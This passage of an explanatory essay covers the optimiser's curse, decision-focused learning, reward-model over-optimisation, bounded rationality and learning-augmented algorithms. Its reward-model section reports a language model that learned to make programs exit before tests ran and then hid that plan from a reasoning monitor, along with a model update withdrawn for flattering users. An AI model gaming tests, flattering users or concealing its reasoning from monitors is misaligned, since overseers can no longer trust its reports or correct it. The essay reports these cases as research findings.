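$$9 - 0.99 \times 8 = 1.08 \quad\text{and}\quad 8 - 0.99 \times 9 = -0.91$$

Dividing each by their sum, 0.17, gives portfolio weights of 635% and −535%. The investor borrows and sells more than five times the portfolio's value of one asset to buy the other. The estimated return is 14.4%, but the actual average return is still 8%, and volatility rises from 20% to 26%.

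Real data produced even more extreme weights. The table shows monthly Sharpe ratios for three of the datasets in the draft. The hindsight column is for a portfolio chosen using the whole period's returns, and the next column is for one chosen using only the previous ten years' returns.

| Assets | Optimised with hindsight | Optimised on past data | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| American industry sectors | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
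| International share indexes | 0.21 | −0.07 | 0.13 |
| American portfolios and four factors | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

The published study tested 14 models on seven datasets. None was consistently better than equal weights by Sharpe ratio, amount of trading, or the safe return an investor would accept in place of the portfolio. Several of the models were designed to handle estimation error. In the draft, one of these moved the estimated returns between 31% and 66% of the way towards a common value, but its weights remained far too extreme. An approach that ignored the estimated returns, minimised risk and banned negative holdings worked better, though it rarely beat equal weights by a statistically significant margin.

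DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated how much data the optimiser would need. If the investor knows the covariances and estimates only the average returns of $N$ assets from $M$ months of data, optimisation does better than equal weights on average when

$$S_*^2 - S_e^2 > \frac{N}{M}$$

Here $S_*$ is the monthly Sharpe ratio of the truly best portfolio and $S_e$ that of equal weights. The left-hand side measures the possible gain, and each asset adds $1/M$ to the loss from estimation error. With Sharpe ratios of 0.15 and 0.12, for example, 25 assets would require about 3,090 months of data. The study's own estimates, based on the American market, are about 3,000 months (250 years) for 25 assets and 6,000 months (500 years) for 50, whereas investors typically use five or ten years of data.

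#### The defence of optimisation

Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, blamed the forecasts fed to the optimiser. Collins, in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, recounts their example from February 2009, when American shares had lost 5.66% a year over the previous five years and bonds had gained about 3%. No sensible investor would have expected shares to go on losing money at that rate, but a mechanical five-year average gives that forecast.

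Kritzman and colleagues built more than 50,000 portfolios from 13 datasets. They estimated returns from long periods before the test, estimated them from all the data available at the time, or ignored returns and minimised risk. The optimised portfolios significantly outperformed equally weighted ones.

Both studies found that averages from a short period are poor forecasts of returns. Ignoring those averages is the most extreme form of shrinkage, with $k = 0$. The studies disagree about how much the optimiser can gain from the remaining information. *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization* (Allen, Lizieri and Satchell, 2019) found substantial gains for investors with modest forecasting ability, but Collins doubts that many investors have that ability. The optimiser's curse also applies when researchers try many portfolio methods and publish the best. Collins cites a 2018 study by Po-Hsuan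 Hsu and colleagues in which correcting for this removed most of the advantage of optimised portfolios.

Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, repeated the original comparison with returns up to 2023. They found no method that beat equal weights on every dataset, although more methods beat equal weights on individual datasets than before. After trading costs, plain optimisation on ten years of data had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.42 on one dataset, where equal weights had 0.19, but 0.06 on another, where equal weights had 0.22.

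### Training a predictor for its decision

Another remedy is to change how the predictor is trained. Standard training penalises every error according to its size, even though many errors don't affect the decision. Suppose a driver chooses each day between a motorway, which always takes 30 minutes, and a back road, which takes 18 minutes on a quiet day, 20 on a normal day and 100 in snow. Suppose also that the forecast for the back road has to change by the same amount from quiet to normal as from normal to snow.

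| Back road | Quiet | Normal | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| True time (minutes) | 18 | 20 | 100 |
| Line with the smallest squared error | 5 | 46 | 87 |
| Line trained for the decision | −15 | 25 | 65 |

A driver who follows the more accurate line takes the motorway on normal days and wastes ten minutes. The other line has more than twice the total squared error, and its forecast for quiet days is impossible, but it leads to the right choice every day.

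*Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (Elmachtoub and Grigas, 2022) trains the predictor on a loss that measures how much worse the chosen option actually is than the best one. On a normal day, this loss is ten minutes for the more accurate line and zero for the other. Gradient descent can't use this loss directly, because it stays the same when the forecast is lowered from 46 to 40 minutes, then drops suddenly at 30, where the choice changes.

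Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore use a substitute called SPO+, which changes gradually. On a normal day, SPO+ is zero for any forecast up to 25 minutes, which is halfway between the two true times, and rises by two for every minute above that. A forecast of 46 gives a loss of 42, which training can reduce step by step. The second line in the table has an SPO+ loss of zero on all three kinds of day.

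This kind of training is most useful when the model is too simple to fit the facts, as the straight line is here. In Elmachtoub and Grigas's tests on routes and portfolios, linear models trained with SPO+ tended to make better decisions than random forests trained for accuracy, even when the true relationship was far from linear. But Yichun Hu, Nathan Kallus and Xiaojie Mao showed in 2022 that if the model can represent the true relationship, training for accuracy can reach good decisions with less data.

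It can also change which data are worth collecting. Liu (2026) argues in *Decision-Focused Learning* that collecting data where the predictions are most uncertain does not suit this purpose. The driver would gain nothing from learning whether the back road takes 90 or 110 minutes in snow.

A maternal health programme in India has tested the approach on real decisions. The programme sends mothers automated voice messages, and health workers can telephone only some of those who are losing interest. A model predicts how each woman's listening will change with and without a call, and an index calculated from these predictions determines whom to call. According to *Decisions and Deployment* (2026), the project trained the model to maximise the listening that its choices would have produced, as estimated from past records. Shresth Verma and colleagues reported in 2023 that, in a six-week trial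 with 9,000 women, this version significantly reduced the decline in listening, while a version trained for accuracy did not.

Training a predictor to produce good decisions is harder than training it for accuracy. The program may have to solve the optimisation problem again for every example at every step, which *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) identifies as the main bottleneck. The loss also has flat stretches and sudden drops that make training unstable. *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning* (Jeon, Bae and colleagues, 2025) combines the two aims by using accuracy to guide the early steps and gradually reducing its influence. A predictor trained only for decisions may also be useless for other purposes, because its predictions can be impossible, such as an arrival 15 minutes before departure.

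### Reward models

Developers of language models face the same problem when they train a system to give answers that people like. People can't judge every answer during training, so they compare a limited number of pairs, and a reward model learns to predict their preferences. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers with high predicted scores. A simpler method, best-of-$n$, generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

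Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in 2022. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, so that they could calculate the "true" score of any answer, and trained smaller reward models on its judgements. As they optimised against a small model, its score kept rising, but the true score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-$n$, the change in the true score followed

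$$d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

where $d$ measures how far the selected answers have moved from the original model's usual ones. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The true score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Since $d$ is 1.18 for 10 answers and 2.43 for 1,000, a system that did best with 10 answers would have lost its entire gain by 1,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, and larger reward models with more training data allowed higher peaks.

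The optimiser's curse alone doesn't explain why the true score falls. If every answer's error follows the same bell curve, the answer with the highest score is still the best choice on average, however many answers there are. The true score falls if a few answers have enormous errors. Suppose that quality and scoring error both have a standard deviation of 1, but one answer in 1,000 contains a trick that gives it the highest possible score, although its quality is 3 standard deviations below average.

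| Answers generated | Chance that at least one uses the trick | Average quality of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | +1.05 |
| 100 | 10% | +1.32 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −1.05 |

Developers often limit how far training can move a language model from its starting point. Thomas Kwa and colleagues proved in 2024 that if very large errors in the predicted reward are common enough, a model can still reach an arbitrarily high predicted reward while staying close to the original and being no more useful.

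One such failure reached the public in an update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and concluded that this had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

Replacing the reward model with automatic tests doesn't remove the problem. The same year, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a model trained on programming tasks had learned to make programs exit before the tests ran. A second language model could detect this by reading the first one's written reasoning. But this monitor was also an imperfect predictor, and when the researchers used it in training to penalise reasoning that revealed such plans, the first model learned to cheat without mentioning it.

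One remedy is to use several reward models and lower an answer's score when they disagree. Thomas Coste and colleagues found in 2023 that this nearly eliminated over-optimisation in best-of-$n$. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found the same year that it helped but did not eliminate the problem, because all the reward models sometimes made the same mistake. In 2025 Audrey Huang and colleagues proposed a selection rule that discounts high scores for answers the original model would rarely give. They proved that its performance, unlike that of best-of-$n$, doesn't get worse as the number of answers grows.

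### When a weaker search gives better results

The optimiser's curse is not in itself a reason to search less. If the options differ in true value and $k$ is 1/2 for all of them, the winner's expected true value rises by half as much as its estimate. On average, a manager with 1,000 options will be more disappointed than one with ten, but will still end up with a better option.

A weaker search does better when the options it leaves out have much less reliable estimates. Equal weights exclude portfolios with holdings of 635% and −535%, whose apparent advantage depends on a tiny difference between two uncertain forecasts. Choosing among ten answers instead of 1,000 makes a rare trick unlikely to appear. If someone knows which estimates are unreliable, shrinking them more strongly is better than weakening the search, because it keeps the good options available.

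Searching deeper in chess can correct a predictor's errors, because the search follows exact rules and replaces part of the estimate with calculation. In the storage example, looking two months ahead likewise corrected the company's decision, even though the value estimates stayed the same. Scoring more candidates with the same faulty predictor does not correct its errors.

To decide how far to search, a developer needs some true measurements that the search has not used. For example, people could rate the answers selected from 1, 4, 16 and 64 candidates, and the developer could use the number of candidates that gives the highest average rating. Picking the highest of four averages is also subject to the optimiser's curse, but the effect is small. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1, an average of 400 ratings has a standard error of 0.05, and the highest average is too high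 by only about 0.05 even if all four settings are equally good.

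## When a learned heuristic is a rational choice

Scoring 64 candidate answers instead of 16 takes four times as much computing, so a developer also has to decide whether a better answer is worth the extra computing. A planner faces the same decision when a solver has found a fairly good schedule and could run for another hour. Standard decision theory doesn't cover this problem, because it assumes that finding the best option takes no time or effort. Since the 1950s, several researchers have proposed theories that include the time and effort of calculation in the decision.

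### Taking the first option that is good enough

In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon suggested that people set an aspiration level and take the first option that reaches it, a strategy he later called satisficing. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, give the example of someone who wants to win at least $5 and can choose among seven gambles. If the second gamble pays at least $5.50 whatever happens, they may take it without looking at the remaining five.

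In simple cases, one can calculate the best aspiration level. Suppose a company is looking for a new supplier. Each quote would save it between £0 and £1,000, with every amount equally likely, and obtaining a quote takes £20 of staff time. If the best quote so far saves $r$ pounds, the next one is better with probability $(1000-r)/1000$, and then by $(1000-r)/2$ on average. The expected gain from one more quote is therefore

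$$\frac{(1000-r)^2}{2000}$$

This equals the £20 cost when $r$ is £800, so the company should accept the first quote that saves at least that much. On average it will need five quotes and save £900, or £800 after paying for them. If it collected 50 quotes and took the best, it would save about £980 but spend £1,000 on the search.

The calculation works because the company knows how the quotes vary and has only one decision to make repeatedly, whether to stop or continue. Russell and Subramanian note in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that Simon's work did not lead to a general method for designing a decision procedure.

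### When further calculation costs more than it gains

The statistician I. J. Good proposed a more general rule in 1968, in connection with computer chess. A program should examine a line of play only if doing so is expected to improve its choice of move by more than the time is worth. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this idea into a theory around 1990. In its simplest form, the value of a computation $c$ is

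$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a \mu_a(\text{after } c)\big] - \max_a \mu_a(\text{now}) - \text{cost}(c)$$

where $\mu_a$ is the estimated value of action $a$. A computation that cannot change the choice gains nothing, however much it teaches the decision-maker.

*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) analyses a problem that shows how the rule works. Suppose a manager can choose one of two projects, each worth £1,000 if it succeeds. The familiar one succeeds half the time, so it is worth £500 on average. The new one's success rate is unknown, with every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. The manager can simulate the new project for £10 a time. After $s$ successes in $n$ simulations, its estimated chance of success is $(s+1)/(n+2)$.

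Before any simulation, both projects appear to be worth £500. One success would raise the estimate for the new project to £667, and one failure would lower it to £333, in which case the manager would choose the familiar project. The first simulation therefore raises the expected value of the choice from £500 to £583 and costs £10.

If it succeeds, another success would raise the estimate to £750 and a failure would lower it to £500, so no single further result would give the manager a reason to switch. Two failures in a row would, because they would lower the estimate to £400. The table compares the expected gain from looking for two such failures with the expected cost, if the manager stops at the first success.

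| Results so far | Estimate for new project | Failures in a row needed to switch | Expected gain | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One success | £667 | 2 | £16.70 | £13.30 |
| Two successes | £750 | 3 | £3.60 | £13.50 |

The manager should run another simulation after one success and choose the new project after two. More elaborate plans for continuing after two successes also lose money on average. A rule that considers only one further simulation would stop after the first success. Hay and colleagues prove that this short-sighted rule never continues when the best policy would stop, but it often stops too early. They also prove that with these figures the best policy never uses more than 22 simulations.

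Following the best policy can sometimes mean spending more on a decision than the decision is worth. Suppose instead that the new project's success rate is either 1/3 or 2/3, with equal probability, and each simulation costs £5. Choosing correctly is worth at most £167. If successes and failures alternate for 34 simulations, the manager has spent £170 and knows no more about the success rate than at the start. The next simulation is still worth its price, as the first was, because the money already spent can't be recovered.

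*Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) shows that the amount of information a calculation provides can be an arbitrarily poor guide to which calculation to choose. For example, a long calculation might settle which of two routes is shorter, which is useful if they differ by 50 km but worthless if they differ by a metre.

The theory is hard to apply exactly because finding the best sequence of calculations is itself a calculation. Tuisov notes that it is generally as hard as the original search, and Russell and Subramanian note that it is often harder. A chess program that worked out exactly which lines to examine would have no time left to examine them. In practice, programs use approximations, which can themselves be learned. *Learning to Select Computations* (2018) trains a rule based on the observation that a calculation's true value lies between the value it would have if it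 were the last one and the value of perfect information. After the manager's first success, these limits are £0 and £42 before costs.

### Choosing a program instead of an action

Russell and Subramanian avoided this difficulty in 1995 by requiring the program to be optimal, rather than each decision it makes. A program is *bounded optimal* if no other program that runs on the same machine would do better in the same environment. Unlike perfect rationality, this standard is always attainable by some program. It also takes time into account, since a chess program that is certain to find the best move but takes $10^{50}$ times too long is useless.

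One of their examples is automated mail sorting. Suppose a parcel arrives every second. One program takes 0.8 seconds and reads 95% of addresses correctly, while another takes two seconds and reads 99% correctly. Out of 100 parcels, the faster program sorts 95 correctly, while the slower one sorts only about 50 because it can handle only every other parcel. The less accurate program is therefore the better choice on this machine, but the more accurate one would be better on a machine three times as fast.

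Lieder and Griffiths apply the same standard to the human mind and call it *resource rationality*. For a given situation, the best heuristic is

$$h^* = \arg\max_{h \in H} \; \mathbb{E}[u(\text{result of } h)] - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost of } h]$$

where $H$ contains only the procedures that a human brain can carry out, and the cost includes whatever else the person could have done with the time. This can explain some apparent irrationality, such as ignoring most of the available facts, as a sensible economy. But people don't always economise well. Lieder and Griffiths cite a 2014 study by Philip Holmes and Jonathan Cohen in which people making quick visual judgements collected more evidence than was worthwhile.

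Both theories fit learned solvers well, because a company chooses a model once and then uses it thousands of times. It can spend months on that choice even if each later decision must take less than a second, though it may not be able to choose well even with that much time.

### Choosing the heuristic can be intractable too

*Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations* (van Rooij, Wright and Wareham, 2012) objects to a common argument for heuristics as it is used in cognitive science. The argument is that finding the best option is intractable, so a mind or a machine must use heuristics, and the heuristic it uses is therefore reasonable. But if a theory describes an ability as solving an NP-hard problem, a fast heuristic cannot explain that ability, because the heuristic solves a different problem. The paper's replies to the usual defences of the argument also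 matter for engineers.

If P ≠ NP, every polynomial-time heuristic for an NP-hard problem fails on infinitely many instances. If it failed on only finitely many, a programmer could store the correct answers to those instances in a table and look there first. The table has a fixed size, so the combined program would still run in polynomial time and would always be correct, and P would equal NP. The failures may still be rare, and may never arise in practice, so one can still defend a heuristic on the grounds that it makes few mistakes.

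Unless P equals NP, a polynomial-time heuristic also cannot guarantee that its answers are always within a fixed number of changes of a correct one. Suppose its solution to any satisfiable formula with 100 variables differed from a correct one in at most three variables. There are only 166,751 ways to change at most three variables, so a computer could try them all and find a correct assignment. With any fixed limit on the number of differences, this search takes polynomial time, so P would equal NP.

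This argument concerns how similar two solutions look, not how good they are. Two tours can have almost the same length while sharing hardly any links, and a haulier cares only about the length. The approximation algorithms described earlier do guarantee that a solution's value is close to the best.

If P ≠ NP, every fixed collection of fast heuristics for the travelling salesman problem misses the shortest tour on some maps. Otherwise, a program could solve the problem quickly by running all the heuristics and keeping the shortest tour they found.

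Accepting an approximate solution does not always make a problem easier. In MAX-3SAT, for example, finding an assignment that satisfies 88% of the clauses is NP-hard, even when all of them can be satisfied. Some exact problems, however, are easy. If every clause has at most two terms, a polynomial-time algorithm can determine whether any assignment satisfies them all.

The defence most relevant to trained models is that the heuristic works on the instances that arise in practice. van Rooij and colleagues accept that this may be true. But then the real task is an easier problem than the one first described, and someone who relies on the heuristic should be able to say what makes its instances easy. Biologists can cite natural selection and related sequences in the case of protein structure, but for many learned solvers nobody has given such an explanation.

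#### The search for a good set of rules

Suppose a rule may use only 20 of 300 available facts, to keep it quick. There are about $7 \times 10^{30}$ ways to choose the 20 facts, without counting the different ways to use them. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020) proves that the choice is hard, which the number of options alone does not.

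They define a problem whose input is a list of situations, the possible actions, and a score for each action in each situation. The task is to find a set of decision rules whose average score reaches a given level. They prove that this is NP-hard for three kinds of design: a toolbox of simple heuristics, a mind made of many specialised modules, and a resource-rational mind. The required score need not be the highest possible, so accepting a lower score does not remove the difficulty.

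A mind that tries every action and picks the best is comparatively easy to design, because a short program can describe the procedure, but running that program takes too long. Using quick heuristics instead moves the hard work from making each decision to choosing the heuristics. Training a neural network similarly moves the work to finding the weights, and finding weights that fit the training data can also be NP-hard, as Blum and Rivest showed for a three-node network.

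Some theorists reply that people need only behave *as if* they optimised. van Rooij, Kwisthout and Wright examined five versions of this reply and concluded that none avoids the problem of intractability.

### What evolution and learning can contribute

Lieder and Griffiths believe that people already have a good procedure for most everyday decisions, which they got from evolution, childhood development and experience rather than by solving the formula for $h^*$ in their heads. They accept that these processes have limits, so they don't expect anyone's heuristics to be perfect.

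Rich and colleagues answer that intractability limits evolution too. Evolution is a random process of variation and selection, and theorists believe that randomness does not make NP-hard problems solvable in polynomial time. If the search for good rules is intractable, even millions of years will not be enough once the problem is large enough.

This answer convincingly counters the claim that evolution finds good heuristics in every possible environment, but no one needs to claim that much. The proof by Rich and colleagues concerns the worst-case list of situations, and people live in only one world. Rich and colleagues themselves suggest that this world may be "friendly", meaning that it mostly presents solvable tasks. Nobody has yet described this friendliness precisely enough to prove that finding good rules is easy in the real world.

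The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and others have identified some features of friendly environments. They judge a heuristic by how well it suits the setting where people use it, an approach called *ecological rationality*. One such heuristic is "take the best". To guess which of two cities is larger, you check the most reliable clue first, such as whether each city is a capital. If the clue favours one city, you choose it and ignore the remaining clues. If not, you go on to the next clue.

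Suppose the correct weights for four yes-or-no clues are 8, 4, 2 and 1. The first clue outweighs the other three together, which total 7, and the second outweighs the last two. Taking the best clue then always gives the same answer as adding up all four. With weights of 4, 3, 3 and 2, the answers can differ because the other clues together can outweigh the first.

A simple rule can even be more accurate than a full calculation when there are too few data to estimate the weights well. In portfolio selection, for example, equal weights often do better than optimised ones for this reason. But people choosing a heuristic rarely know in advance whether it suits the environment, so they have to test it.

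### Choosing an algorithm from a sample

In 1976, the computer scientist John Rice described the task of choosing the best algorithm for a given problem instance. Gupta and Roughgarden (2015), in *A PAC Approach to Application-Specific Algorithm Selection*, worked out how much testing a reliable choice requires. Their model assumes that instances come at random from a fixed but unknown distribution. The user runs every candidate algorithm on a sample of instances and picks the one with the best average performance.

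If there are $k$ algorithms and every score lies between 0 and 1, a standard result in statistics gives a sufficient sample size. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every average is within $\varepsilon$ of its true value if the number of sampled instances is at least

$$m = \frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

The chosen algorithm is then at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best candidate. With ten algorithms, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and a 95% probability of success, about 1,200 instances are enough. With 1,000 algorithms, the number rises only to about 2,100. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to 0.01 raises the number for ten algorithms to about 30,000.

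Gupta and Roughgarden extended this to infinite families of algorithms. One family packs a knapsack with items in decreasing order of $v/s^\rho$, where $v$ is an item's value, $s$ is its size, and $\rho \ge 0$. Items are ranked by value when $\rho = 0$ and by value per unit of size when $\rho = 1$. As $\rho$ increases, any two items change places at most once. An instance with 100 items has 4,950 pairs, so varying $\rho$ produces at most 4,951 different rankings. A nearly optimal $\rho$ can therefore be found from a moderate sample of instances.

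The American government's 2016 auction of broadcasting frequencies used a heuristic chosen in much this way. The heuristic decided which television stations would keep their licences, favouring valuable stations that interfered with few others. No way of combining these two criteria was obviously best, so the designers compared versions on artificial instances. Gupta and Roughgarden regard their theorem as a justification for this kind of trial and error when the family of rules is simple enough.

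Choosing a different algorithm for each instance can improve on this. SATzilla, the satisfiability system described earlier, won numerous medals at a 2007 competition by doing so. But the prediction has to take less computation than solving the instance. In Kang's auctions, a small network that predicted how badly the greedy rule would do took less than a millisecond and identified 98% of the auctions on which the rule failed.

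This theory answers part of the objection by van Rooij and colleagues. A user can check that a heuristic works on a representative sample without being able to explain why it works. But the result only compares the algorithms on the list, all of which may be poor. It also gives the number of instances that is enough, but not the time needed to find the best algorithm in a large family. Running ten programs on 1,200 instances is feasible, but finding the best setting of a million network weights may not be. The guarantee also no longer applies if new instances come from a different distribution than the sample.

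### Keeping a guarantee when the prediction is wrong

Some algorithms use a prediction but limit the damage if it is wrong. The standard example is ski rental. Suppose renting skis costs £10 a day and buying them costs £100. A skier should buy at once if they will ski for more than ten days and rent if they will ski for fewer, but they don't know how long the season will last.

Without a prediction, the skier can rent for nine days and buy on the tenth. If the season is shorter than ten days, this costs as little as possible. Otherwise, the skier pays £190 when £100 would have been enough. This rule never costs more than twice the minimum, and no deterministic rule can guarantee a smaller multiple for every purchase price.

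Suppose a model predicts the length of the season. A skier who trusts the prediction pays the minimum when it is right. But if the model predicts a short season and the skier skis for 100 days, renting costs £1,000 when buying would have cost £100, and a longer season would make the ratio worse.

*Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024; first presented in 2018) adjusts the day of purchase according to how much the skier trusts the model. Let $b$ be the number of days of rental that would cost as much as buying the skis, which is 10 here, and let $\lambda$ be a number between 0 and 1, with smaller values meaning more trust. If the model predicts at least $b$ days of skiing, the skier buys on day $\lambda b$. Otherwise, the skier buys on day $b/\lambda$. Both values are rounded up to a whole day.

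With $\lambda = 0.5$, a skier who expects a long season buys on the fifth day and pays £40 + £100 = £140. If the season is long, that is 1.4 times the minimum. In the worst case, the season ends on the fifth day. Renting throughout would have cost £50, so the skier pays 2.8 times the minimum.

In general, a skier who buys on day $\lambda b$ pays at most $(1+\lambda)b$. If the prediction is right, the minimum is $b$ and the ratio is at most $1+\lambda$. If it is wrong, the minimum can be as low as $\lambda b$, which gives

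$$\frac{(1+\lambda)b}{\lambda b} = 1 + \frac{1}{\lambda}$$

The same limit holds when a season is wrongly predicted to be short, because the skier pays at most $b + b/\lambda$, whereas buying at once would have cost $b$.

| Rule | Limit if the prediction is right | Limit if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 2 | 2 |
| $\lambda = 0.5$ | 1.5 | 3 |
| $\lambda = 0.2$ | 1.2 | 6 |
| Complete trust | 1 | none |

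How much to trust the model depends on how often it is right. If it is right with probability $q$, the weighted average of the two limits is below 2 only when $q$ exceeds $1/(1+\lambda)$. For $\lambda = 0.5$, the model must be right more than two thirds of the time. If it is right 90% of the time, the average is lowest at $\lambda = 1/3$, where it is 1.6. Actual costs may be well below these limits. Kumar and colleagues prove that the ratio rises gradually with the size of the prediction error, so small errors do little harm.

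Later work improved on the original algorithm. If the model predicts a short season, the skier can plan to buy on day 10 instead of day 20. The cost is still the minimum when the prediction is right, and the worst ratio when it is wrong falls from 2.9 to 1.9. *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) builds this into a rule whose guarantee depends on the particular prediction.

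Choosing the day at random also helps. For expensive skis and $\lambda = 0.5$, the limits on the average cost fall from 1.5 and 3 to about 1.27 and 2.54. According to *Learning-Augmented Algorithms for Online Vertex Cover* (2026), Alexander Wei and Fred Zhang established in 2020 the best possible guarantee for wrong predictions, given the guarantee for right ones. *Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice* (2026) uses a predicted probability for each length of season instead of a single predicted length, and still has a worst-case guarantee.

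A company that chooses between renting and buying servers faces the same problem. For routing and packing, the simplest protection is to also run a classical algorithm and keep the better answer. Both methods work because the user can fall back on something that doesn't depend on the model. An investor who acts on a wrong forecast usually has no such fallback.

### Guessing with a model and checking exactly

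A much less reliable model can still be useful if a computer can check its answers exactly. Suppose that a model finds a correct proof in 2% of attempts, each attempt takes ten minutes and checking it takes one. If the attempts are independent, the first correct proof takes 50 attempts on average, or about nine hours. The checker rejects every wrong proof, so the model's mistakes only lengthen the search, whereas someone who accepted the first answer unchecked would be wrong 98% of the time.

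More search is also safe in this case, because an exact checker, unlike a reward model, has no scoring errors to exploit. But if the model makes the same mistake on every attempt, the search may never succeed.

A small program verifies proofs written in Lean, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote them. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis released in November 2026 ran to 17 million lines, too many for a person to check by hand. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) reports that Lean's community certified the proof the day after its release, following several independent computer checks.

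Whether a statement has a formal proof of at most a given length is a question in NP, because a computer can check a proposed proof quickly. Finding such proofs was once a standard example of what P = NP would make possible. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow recalls a joke from 2000, when the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of seven famous problems. The joke was that anyone who proved P = NP would earn $7 million, because they could use the result to solve the other six.

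Fortnow's "Optiland" is a world with the benefits of P = NP where cryptography still works. He argued in 2022 that machine learning was leading towards it, though he thought AI was still far from filling in the details of his informal proofs. Less than five years later, AI models were finding proofs themselves, including a computer-checked one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. He now asks what, apart from breaking codes, anyone could do with P = NP that they could not do by other means.

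If P = NP, a polynomial-time algorithm would find a proof of a given length whenever one existed and report when none did, whereas a learned model that fails to find a proof may have missed one. If the algorithm were fast enough to use, it could also confirm whether a model's travelling-salesman tour is the shortest. Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity in December that AI was providing "some of" the benefits of P = NP, and that P = NP would speed up progress on problems such as curing diseases.

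Checking also has limits. Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to make sure that the statement means what they intended. Many decisions have no quick check at all. Confirming a modest trading advantage from returns can take decades, and it would take as long even if P = NP, because the obstacle is missing information.

### The conditions together

A learned heuristic is a reasonable choice when it gives better results than the available alternatives on a representative sample, using the same total resources. The conditions in the table make this more likely, but they need not all hold, because one can make up for another. For example, a mathematician can safely try a learned heuristic on a single theorem unlike any in the training data, because a proof checker will reject an invalid proof. Google's data-centre rule comes with no guarantee for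 any single job, but engineers could test it on a huge number of past jobs, and one poor placement does little harm.

| Condition | Why it favours a learned heuristic | A case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated, similar instances | They spread the cost of training and make test results a good guide to later performance | A company plans the layout of its only factory |
| No adequate exact solver | The model does not have to compete with a proven optimum | Concorde finds the shortest tour of 100 cities in a fifth of a second |
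| Tight deadlines | A quick estimate is worth more than a better answer that comes too late | A planner can leave a solver running overnight |
| Checkable answers | The user can reject wrong answers, so they cost only time | An investor receives a forecast for the next 20 years |
| Tolerable errors | Good average results can make up for occasional bad ones | One wrong setting could destroy a power station |
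| Stable data | The patterns in the training data continue to hold | Other traders copy a profitable signal until it disappears |
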